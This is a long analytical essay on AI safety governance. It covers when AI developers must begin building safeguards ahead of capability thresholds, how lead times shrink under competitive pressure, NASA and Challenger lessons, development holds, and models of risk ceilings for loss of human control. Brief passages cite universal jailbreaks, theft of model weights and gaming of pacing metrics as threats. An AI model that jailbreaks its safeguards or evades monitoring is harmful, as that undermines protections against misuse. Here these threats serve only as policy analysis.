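In the running example at 10x annual growth, the threshold is 24 months or 100x away, and the developer must start work on safeguards when 21.5 months or 62x remain. Suppose that after two months a test shows that effective compute has grown 2.15x instead of the expected 1.5x. By the calendar, 22 months remain and the developer has two weeks of slack. By compute, only 100 ÷ 2.15 = 46x remains, which is already below 62x, so work should begin immediately.

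That test result also changes the forecast. Growth of 46x takes 20 months at the old pace. The new pace, 2.15x in two months, is equivalent to 100x a year and would shorten that to ten months. Two months of data are not enough to show that the new pace will last, but even if it doesn't, progress is already two months ahead of the old forecast. The planner should therefore use 20 months as the new central forecast and ten months as the fast scenario, and should treat the fast scenario as more likely if later tests confirm the new pace.

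The second date is only as reliable as the estimate of the compute distance to the threshold. Anthropic could not vouch for an extrapolation of 6x, and 62x is much longer. If the distance is wrong by a factor of two, the date moves by 3.6 months at 10x growth per year, and the spread of arrival dates should include that error. The calendar forecast should therefore be given most weight while the threshold is years away, and effective compute should be given more as the threshold gets closer.

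Close to the threshold, the developer needs a second and smaller buffer for testing and switching on the finished safeguard. Converted to months at the fastest plausible growth rate, it should satisfy

buffer ≥ test interval + time to run the tests + time to respond

Testing every three months, with one month to run the tests and one month to respond, adds up to five months. If compute grows 10x a year, a 6x buffer easily covers that period. If it grows 100x a year, the same buffer lasts only 4.7 months, so the developer needs a buffer of at least 6.8x or more frequent tests. With tests every six months, the developer needs a buffer of about 22x. These figures assume steady growth, so a developer planning one very large run should also work out how fast that run will pass each multiple, and test during it.

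The developer should test again whenever it adopts a new post-training method, because such methods can arrive between scheduled tests and add little training compute. It should also test again whenever it lets its models use much more computation on each answer.

Governments can follow the same rule with less information. They rarely see a company's effective compute, but they can watch public test scores and ask developers to report how far their models are from each threshold. A law could set a deadline for safeguards a fixed number of months away and bring it forward if any model reaches a specified test result first.

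## Keeping the lead time from being cut under competitive pressure

Starting work on safeguards at the right time is of little use if the developer loses the lead time before the capability arrives. As rivals release new models, managers are more likely to cut the lead time in small steps, each with a reasonable explanation, than to cancel it outright, which is rare.

### How a lead time shrinks

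Suppose a developer plans a lead time of 12 months. The engineers start a month late because they are still finishing another product. Nobody hurries because most of a year is left, and the work takes two months longer than necessary. This is an example of Parkinson's law, which says that work expands to fill the time available. Together, the delays cut the lead time to 9 months.

Managers can bring the figure back to 12 without recovering any time. They can drop one kind of attacker from the requirements, cut a month of testing, and decide that the threshold refers to a slightly more capable model, which moves the forecast arrival date a month later.

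| Change | Lead time on paper | Lead time on the original terms | What the records would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 12 months | 12 months | Approved dates and definitions |
| Work starts a month late | 11 | 11 | A gap between approval and the first staff assigned |
| Work expands by two months | 9 | 9 | Milestones slip with no new requirement or logged problem |
| Narrower safeguard saves a month | 10 | 9 | Edits to the requirements as the deadline gets closer |
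| Shorter testing saves a month | 11 | 9 | Fewer days of testing, or tests moved until after release |
| Re-read threshold moves the forecast a month | 12 | 9 | A new definition without new evidence about the danger |

The last three changes are the hardest to notice because the lead time seems to recover. A developer can catch them by keeping the original definitions and calculating the lead time under both those and the new ones. Even 9 months is optimistic, since that figure is correct only if somebody eventually does the work the team dropped.

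Teams learn more about a threat as they work, so a changed definition doesn't prove bad faith, but the direction of the changes can be evidence of it. If honest revisions were equally likely to add or remove work, five in a row would all remove work about 3% of the time.

### What AI developers have changed

Most of the dated examples come from Anthropic, partly because it publishes a log of changes to its policy. A company that published less might seem to change its policy less often even if it didn't.

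Anthropic doubled its test interval to six months in October 2024 to give teams time to test thoroughly and improve their methods. That is a fair reason, but if a model is equally likely to cross a threshold at any point between scheduled tests, the change also doubles the average wait until the next test, from 1.5 months to 3.

In May 2025, just before it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security standard they had to meet. The standard already didn't require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new wording excluded all insiders working for a state, and sophisticated insiders generally. Anthropic argued that the biological threat comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause this than a theft. It also argued that few employees could steal a model. The argument is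 weaker if the thief publishes the weights, since a single theft then gives everyone an unguarded model.

Anthropic has also reworded thresholds. Its February 2026 policy set one at the point where AI could compress two years of progress into one. This could mean doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the overall rate of progress, and in April Anthropic said it had always meant the second. Models will probably reach the second later than the first, because progress also depends on computing power. Anthropic considered this a clarification that did not significantly change the policy. In May it revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists both updates under their own headings, so an outside forecaster can at least see that the thresholds changed.

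The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause if safeguards were not ready. The new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic gave three reasons for the change: its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards. Semafor reported an Anthropic executive saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

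Anthropic also considered defining the higher safety levels so that compliance would be easy, and rejected the idea as contrary to the policy's intent. Openly dropping a commitment damages it more than narrowing a definition does, but outsiders can see the change and respond.

The remaining commitments depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone will soon have a model able to speed up research dramatically, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors at that capability level can make such a case, it will delay as needed to match them. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

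Other leading developers have similar escape clauses. Since April 2025, OpenAI has said that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. Its conditions are stricter than the critics' summary suggests, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them. Google's framework of February 2025 made its adoption of some protocols depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

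The evidence on shorter testing is less direct. The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some testers had less than a week with a new model, whereas GPT-4's testers had six months. Automated tests can do in hours what once took people weeks, so a shorter period may not mean less testing. But automation can't speed up a biology laboratory experiment. Anthropic found that more powerful models were available before its own laboratory study ended.

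Only the February 2026 change and the OpenAI and Google clauses refer to competitors. Competition may have influenced the rest, but the public record doesn't show it.

### Whether one developer's restraint matters

*The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety organized in November 2026, accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the statement had over 1,000 signatories within a week. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organizers specifically cite the loss of the pause commitments. The charge of weakening is accurate, but "quietly" is unfair because Anthropic announced that change and explained it at length.

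Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now give no weight to any AI company's safety commitments. Such distrust would also hurt government planners, because they would have to plan as if a developer will release a model it has promised to hold back.

Anthropic defends giving up the commitment by arguing that overall risk depends on every developer. It says that if one pauses while the rest continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused loses its influence and its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic also writes in its policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the commitment before it was tested. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes the danger as a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed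 up development, which encourages further loosening.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that competition drives a race to the bottom, but argues that a leading company can counter it by example. Amodei, who is Anthropic's chief executive, says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in it. A researcher who resigned was less hopeful, publicly describing colleagues as "locked in a race to get there first" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Soares (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, leaves open whether it is moral to race more safely than others, but argues that anyone who does so must do everything possible to change the circumstances that make racing seem necessary.

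The claim that one developer's restraint achieves little is stronger for some risks than for others. Suppose three developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 27%. If one developer cuts its own chance to 1%, the total falls to 20%, a worthwhile reduction that requires nothing from the other two. Restraint does much less to postpone the first arrival of a capability. A developer three months ahead of its rivals can postpone it by at most three months, because the rivals will then reach it themselves.

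### What race models predict

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) describes this pressure with a small model. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's *s* is the chance that it avoids disaster. A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other.

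Take two teams that know each other's skill, with the leader ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower therefore holds back if

*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ ÷ *e*

The leader chooses a safety level of Δ ÷ *e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead and *e* is the level of enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and the greatest enmity, *e* = 1, it chooses 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity or doubling the lead raises safety to 0.6. Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a significant lead follows the same logic.

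The model also predicts that more teams can increase the danger, as can better information about everyone's capabilities, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts back on safety.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that there is one prize, that each team chooses once, and that safety brings no benefit except avoiding disaster. Real developers release many models, share a market, and can win customers or staff by being careful. *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) studies a race that runs over many rounds. If teams can win soon, those that ignore safety come out ahead. In longer races, the outcome depends on the risks of setbacks and punishment, and regulation helps only where individual and collective interests conflict. Neither model can predict how many months a developer will cut from the lead time, but both suggest that the pressure is worst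 when the race is close and nearly over, which is also when safeguards have to be ready.

### How NASA protects its schedule reserve

Spacecraft teams face a similar temptation, since a planet may move out of position before testing is finished. NASA's Goddard center has a rule that projects should hold at least one month of spare time per year of work until assembly and testing begin, and two months per year from then until the spacecraft ships. The rate doubles because a problem found late leaves less time to recover. The budget must also be able to pay the team during the spare months.

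NASA also splits control of the reserve. It generally commits to a budget and launch date that a large project has a 70% chance of meeting, but can give the project manager a tighter plan with a 50% chance. Officials above the project control the extra money and time. In the running example, the corrected build has a median of 15.6 months and a log standard deviation of 0.4, so it has a 70% chance of finishing within 15.6 × exp(0.4 × 0.524), or 19.2 months. The safeguard team would plan for 15.6 months, and someone outside the team would control the other 3.6 months.

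Schedule reserves can still run out. NASA's 2011 plan for the James Webb Space Telescope included more than a year of reserve before a launch in October 2018. Congress had GAO report on the project every year, so outsiders could see how much reserve was left. Workers then damaged valves with the wrong solvent, and the sunshield tore during tests. Public reporting did not prevent the delay, but NASA took the extra time instead of skipping the tests. The telescope launched in December 2021 and worked.

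### The Challenger launch decision

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket, past rubber seals called O-rings.

Gas had damaged these seals on earlier flights. In one case it had eroded a seal by a third of its radius, and managers called this a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission that investigated the accident, objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all. A bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under its normal load has no safety factor, because its design has already failed.

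NASA's Marshall center, which managed the boosters, made the problem a formal constraint on launches in 1985, then waived it for six flights in a row. The commission found that the senior officials who approved Challenger's launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

On the evening before the launch, engineers at the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, advised against flying below 53°F (12°C), the seal temperature on the coldest earlier flight. Marshall's managers challenged them. Thiokol's managers conferred privately and then approved the launch. The air temperature at launch was 36°F (2°C). The engineers had in effect been asking NASA to show that the launch was safe, but the burden of proof fell on them instead.

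The sociologist Diane Vaughan argues in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that managers did not knowingly break the rules. Each flight that survived damage made the next one look acceptable, which she calls the normalization of deviance. A developer could similarly come to accept shortened tests after releasing several models with them and seeing no visible harm. It could also reverse the burden of proof by treating a model as below a threshold until tests prove otherwise.

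### Which protections suit AI safeguards

Having someone outside the safeguard team control the reserve should work, provided that person has no release date to meet. After the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, investigators recommended that NASA give control of safety waivers to an independent technical authority with no responsibility for schedule or cost. Anthropic's arrangement is weaker. Its chief executive and the official in charge of the policy normally make the final decision on a risk report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to represent the company's public mission, must also approve it if the case for going ahead relies heavily on rivals being as dangerous. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Nobody in this arrangement keeps a reserve of months outside the safeguard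 team's control.

A board can still rewrite the rules, and its members feel the same commercial pressure as managers. An outside evaluator is more independent but has to rely on the company for information. A sensible division of authority would let the team use its own buffer, require a safety official's signature for anything more, and send every change of definition to someone outside the company.

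The practice of publishing how much reserve is left also applies to lead times. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording and target date of goals that the company has completed or meaningfully modified, so readers can check a finished safeguard against what the company first promised. But it doesn't show a lead time, because it doesn't pair the goals with forecasts of when dangerous capabilities will arrive. Publishing those forecasts would reveal to rivals how close the company thinks it is to those capabilities, which makes a race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A developer could publish the readiness dates and give the arrival forecasts to a regulator in confidence.

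Law is the only one of these protections that also binds competitors, so it addresses Anthropic's main objection to acting alone. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and to publish any material change with a justification within 30 days. That would reveal when a company had narrowed a safeguard or reinterpreted a threshold, but the company could still make the change. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the more than $81 billion Anthropic raised when it went public in November 2026.

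Companies can also keep their stricter promises where the law can't enforce them. OpenAI says its Frontier Governance Framework covers specific legal obligations, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond them. A law aimed at lead times would need to set the definitions and require developers to get an outside body's consent before loosening them. Amodei now proposes legislation that includes embedded evaluators and speed limits on self-improving AI. His company's six-week delay to its next frontier model shows that a developer can still hold back voluntarily, but planners can't rely on this because the company is free not to do it again.

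### Allowing for the months that will be lost

Until such protections exist, a planner should expect to lose some of the lead time and plan a longer one:

planned lead time = lead time needed ÷ (1 − share usually lost)

If a developer needs 12 months of lead time and usually loses a quarter of what it plans to competitive pressure, it should plan for 16 months (12 ÷ 0.75). A 15-month plan would leave only 11.25 months. If the loss is a fixed three months however long the plan is, 15 months is enough.

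Ignoring the loss of lead time understates the chance that safeguards will be late. If the running example's original errors follow a bell curve, safeguards have a 3.7% chance of being late with a 12-month lead time and a 9% chance if it shrinks to 9 months. A 16-month lead time would require starting a 12-month build 28 months before the forecast arrival, but the example has only 24 months.

The one-quarter loss is an illustration. A developer can estimate its own figure from past projects by dividing the lead time that survived in each, measured on the original terms, by the lead time first planned, and subtracting the result from 1. The share lost will vary, which adds a little to the margin. Meeting the 5% target takes 11.0 months of surviving lead time. That requires planning 14.7 months if the loss is always 25%, or about 15.1 if it averages 25% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage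 points.

The allowance should cover only what the corrected build estimate leaves out. Overruns are measured from the decision to go ahead, so the correction from 12 months to 15.6 already includes slow work and late staffing after that date. It does not include problems such as late approval, a reinterpreted threshold or testing that the team cut to finish on time.

People may also waste a larger share of a longer lead time. If the team sees 16 months and loses a third instead of a quarter, 10.7 months remain, less than the 11.0 it needs. The extra four months are safer if someone outside the team holds them, releases them only for a specific problem, and records the reason.

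## What to do when the required lead time is longer than the time left

With its most cautious figures, the running example cannot meet its target. The corrected build has a median of 15.6 months and a log standard deviation of 0.4, and the arrival forecast has a spread of 0.5. The pooled spread is 0.64, so for a 5% chance of being late, work has to start when the forecast arrival is still

15.6 × exp(1.645 × 0.64) = 44.7 months away

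The developer has 24 months left, almost 21 months less than the required lead time. If the developer starts today, the safeguard has a 25% chance of being late. A late safeguard is 7 months late on average, so the expected time unprotected is 1.8 months.

Better forecasting would not close the gap. Even if the developer knew the capability would arrive in exactly 24 months, the safeguards would still have a 14% chance of being late because their build time is uncertain.

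### Partial protection

The developer may be able to build a weaker safeguard in the time left, such as a filter for only the most dangerous requests. Suppose this interim safeguard takes 6 months, stops 70% of the harm, and delays the full safeguard by 2 months because the same engineers build both. The full safeguard's chance of being late rises from 25% to 31%, but the chance of having no protection at all falls to 1.5%, and expected harm falls by more than half. With the other numbers unchanged, the interim safeguard is worth the delay if it stops at least a third of the harm.

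Restricting release reduces the number of people who could misuse an unprotected model. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has paused model launches. A developer can also withdraw a model that customers reach only through its servers. According to Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, the US government had Anthropic's best models taken off the market for twenty days in June 2026. Nobody can withdraw published weights. Restricting release also doesn't prevent theft or harm from a model inside the company.

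A developer can also switch a safeguard on before it is finished, or before tests show that the model needs it, as Anthropic did with its ASL-3 protections. Suppose the safeguard is a filter, and the last three months of building it are for testing and for reducing the number of harmless requests it blocks. Switching it on before that work cuts the chance of having no protection to 16%, but frustrates more users and leaves a filter that attackers can get past more easily.

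The table compares these measures and a hold on development, using invented figures for how well each works. It gives harm in months of full exposure, so two months at half exposure count as one.

| Measure | Chance of no safeguard on arrival | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Full safeguard only | 25% | 1.8 months |
| Interim safeguard after 6 months, stopping 70% of harm | 1.5% | 0.8 months |
| Release restricted to a tenth of normal exposure | 25% | 0.2 months |
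| Switched on 3 months early, stopping half the harm until finished | 16% | 1.3 months |
| Development hold that works nine times in ten | 2.5% | 0.2 months |

Restricted release looks as good as a hold here only because the table assumes that all the harm comes from users. The measures also work better together, since a hold is easier to keep if a partial safeguard is already running.

### Holding development until the safeguard is ready

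If a developer reliably stops short of the threshold until its safeguard works, its own models cannot cross first. The arrival date becomes the later of two dates: when the capability would otherwise have arrived, and when the safeguard is ready. The planner then has to estimate how likely the hold is to fail:

chance of being late = chance that a hold is needed × chance that it fails

In the example, a hold is needed 25% of the time, so it has to work at least 80% of the time to meet the 5% target. Suppose there is a 10% chance that tests miss the crossing, a 10% chance that managers resume too soon, and a 5% chance that someone steals the weights and continues the training elsewhere. If these failures are independent of each other and of the need for a hold, the hold works 77% of the time and the chance of being late is 5.8%, which is above the target. But the failures may well be more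 likely when a hold is needed. A developer is most likely to need one when progress is faster than expected, which is also when its tests are most out of date and its rivals are closest.

A hold also has to last long enough. A hold of up to three months lowers the chance of being late only from 25% to 17%, while a hold of up to a year lowers it to just over 4%, which meets the target. The 2026 holds with published lengths were much shorter: two weeks for one kind of training at OpenAI, and at least six weeks for Anthropic's next training run. OpenAI's leaders also said they paused training and evaluation of their top models in September, "at a real competitive cost", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

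A government has to consider every developer, so if only the leading developer pauses, the government gains at most the length of that developer's lead. If the lead is three months, the government's chance of being unprepared is still about 17%. Three months is realistic, since Amodei says US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Published weights also limit the time gained from a pause, because anyone with enough computing power can train an open model further while the companies wait.

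Developers could deal with competition from rivals by agreeing to a joint hold. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one in November 2026, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Developers would commit not to cross a common limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reaches a concrete milestone. The limit would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Planners who don't know how long safeguards will take to build need a hold like this, which depends on readiness instead of a date.

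The limit on pre-training perplexity is the weak part of Pachocki's proposal. Pachocki expects new capabilities beyond the limit but does not know which, and writes that "we may not be testing for them today". Davidmanheim points out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's perplexity scores are not comparable, because Anthropic's models divide the same text into more pieces. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think such a limit would help, but less than other ways of slowing development, partly because developers could game the score (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). They also note that, as Pachocki concedes, the limit misses progress made after the main training run.

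### Combining a risk ceiling with a deadline

A hold cannot last indefinitely if a rival is catching up. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator that promises to keep the risk of an irreversible loss of human control over AI under a ceiling and to delay development by no more than a fixed time. The model covers the period from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This period lasts 18 months at full speed, and the regulator allows up to 12 months of delay, so at most 30 months are available.

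Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the danger of every later model. Without it, the final model's hazard (the rate at which catastrophe strikes) would be about 57 times the ceiling. On a logarithmic scale, research has to remove ln 57, or about 4.05. With all computing power devoted to safety, it removes at most 0.236 a month, so

minimum time = 4.05 ÷ 0.236 = 17.2 months

That fits within 30 months, but the calculation assumes that safety research is as productive as the model's fitted value. If it is less than 0.57 times as productive as that (17.2 ÷ 30), no plan can keep both promises. Even 0.57 may not be enough, because the calculation leaves no computing power for developing the final model.

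Gan also gives a plan that does work if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. The developer spends the first 12 months on safety research alone, then follows its original development path a year late. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so development needs one eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. At 0.69 of the fitted productivity, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% for developing at full speed with the fitted productivity. Customers get nothing for the first 30 months and lose 13% of the value of their services over five years. At the full fitted productivity, a version of the plan reduces that loss to 4.1%. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results do not show whether any plan works.

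A regulator would need to know how productive safety research is, but nobody has measured it. If the logarithm of that productivity had a standard deviation of 0.5 around the fitted value, there would be a 13% chance that no plan could keep both promises and a 23% chance that Gan's plan would fail.

The other inputs are also judgments. The 18 months, the 75%, the one-year limit and a 40% chance of catastrophe under a regulatory regime that caps risk all come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan treats that regime as a 12-month pause and uses it to calculate the fitted productivity. Gan then set the ceiling at the level where one way of enforcing it uses exactly the 12 months allowed. The factor of 57 therefore depends partly on the deadline, and the 17.2 months is not independent evidence that a year's delay is enough.

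Gan finds that a lower estimate of full-speed risk leaves the productivity limits unchanged, but this is because the ceiling falls with it. If the full-speed risk were 25% and the regulator kept the original ceiling, the minimum would drop from 17.2 months to about 10.5. But if half of what researchers learn about early models no longer applies to the final ones, Gan's plan needs slightly more than the fitted productivity.

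The model is more useful for comparing ways to use a delay. In the main scenario, a 12-month pause cuts the chance of catastrophe by 55 percentage points if the freed computing power goes to safety research, but by only 12 if all computing power goes to customers. Part of that difference arises because Gan starts the two pauses in different months. If research is only a quarter as productive as the fitted value, a ceiling raises the risk by 20 points, because the developer spends many more months running dangerous models.

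### Anthropic's six-week delay

In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should slow down so that risk prevention can keep up. On November 30, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and said that no incident had prompted the decision. Lotz reports that the company would extend the delay if necessary.

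The AI Futures Project estimates that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says the model behind this estimate probably understates the delay slightly. In the running example, where the safeguards have a 25% chance of being late, postponing the capability by two to three days lowers that chance by about a quarter of a percentage point. Postponing it by six weeks would lower the chance to 21%.

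The estimate is so small mainly because Anthropic continued its research. Its staff can keep improving their methods, so a run that starts in January can use better methods than one that started in November. Growing computing power also lets a developer catch up. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start delays the end of the period by only 5.2 months if the developer then returns to its usual share of research.

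A short wait can matter more if it is repeated for every new model. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Lifland estimates that repeating this wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026) says in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that 14 days is hopelessly inadequate. All the numerical estimates come from the AI Futures Project's models, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation.

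Rivals reduce the gain further. A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), models three competing developers who finish the same period in 18 months. A common rule that served their joint interests would extend it to 69 months. If one developer adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and a small slowdown by one has almost no effect on the others. These figures also depend on assumed inputs, including the size of the reward for finishing first.

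One developer's delay can still slow others that depend on copying it. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that slowing US companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to learn from and less to steal. This is a good reason to expect some benefit abroad, but it applies less to US rivals with strong research of their own.

The six weeks are more useful for protecting the delayed model itself. If Anthropic's security team uses the time well, it gains up to six weeks to prepare before there are new weights to steal. A planner should therefore count the delay separately for each threat, as up to six weeks for theft of that model's weights and a few days for the arrival of a dangerous capability.

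### Accepting a higher risk openly

If these measures still leave too much risk, Gan's options are to relax the ceiling or the deadline, improve safety research, or make the final model less dangerous. A developer may relax its target, as Anthropic did in a broader sense when it dropped its commitment to pause even if other developers did not. Under the newsvendor rule, raising the accepted chance of being late from 5% to 25% implies that a month without the safeguard is only three times as bad as a month of having it ready early, rather than 19 times.

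The developer should also compare the risk with the cost of a hold. If a hold costs $1 billion a month, that is well below the $5.6 billion of monthly cyber harm that Anterola and colleagues' estimates imply for public access, but well above the $83 million they imply for restricted access. Considering cyber harm alone, the hold is worth its cost only if the developer would otherwise release the model publicly. A risk of mass deaths could justify a hold even if the alternative is restricted access.

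A developer can also accept the risk without admitting it, by going back to the original 12-month build estimate and 25% errors, which make the same project appear to have a 2.5% chance of being late. Accepting the risk openly means approving the plan with a stated 25% chance of being late, naming the person who made the decision, and setting a date to reconsider it, such as the month when the interim safeguard is due.
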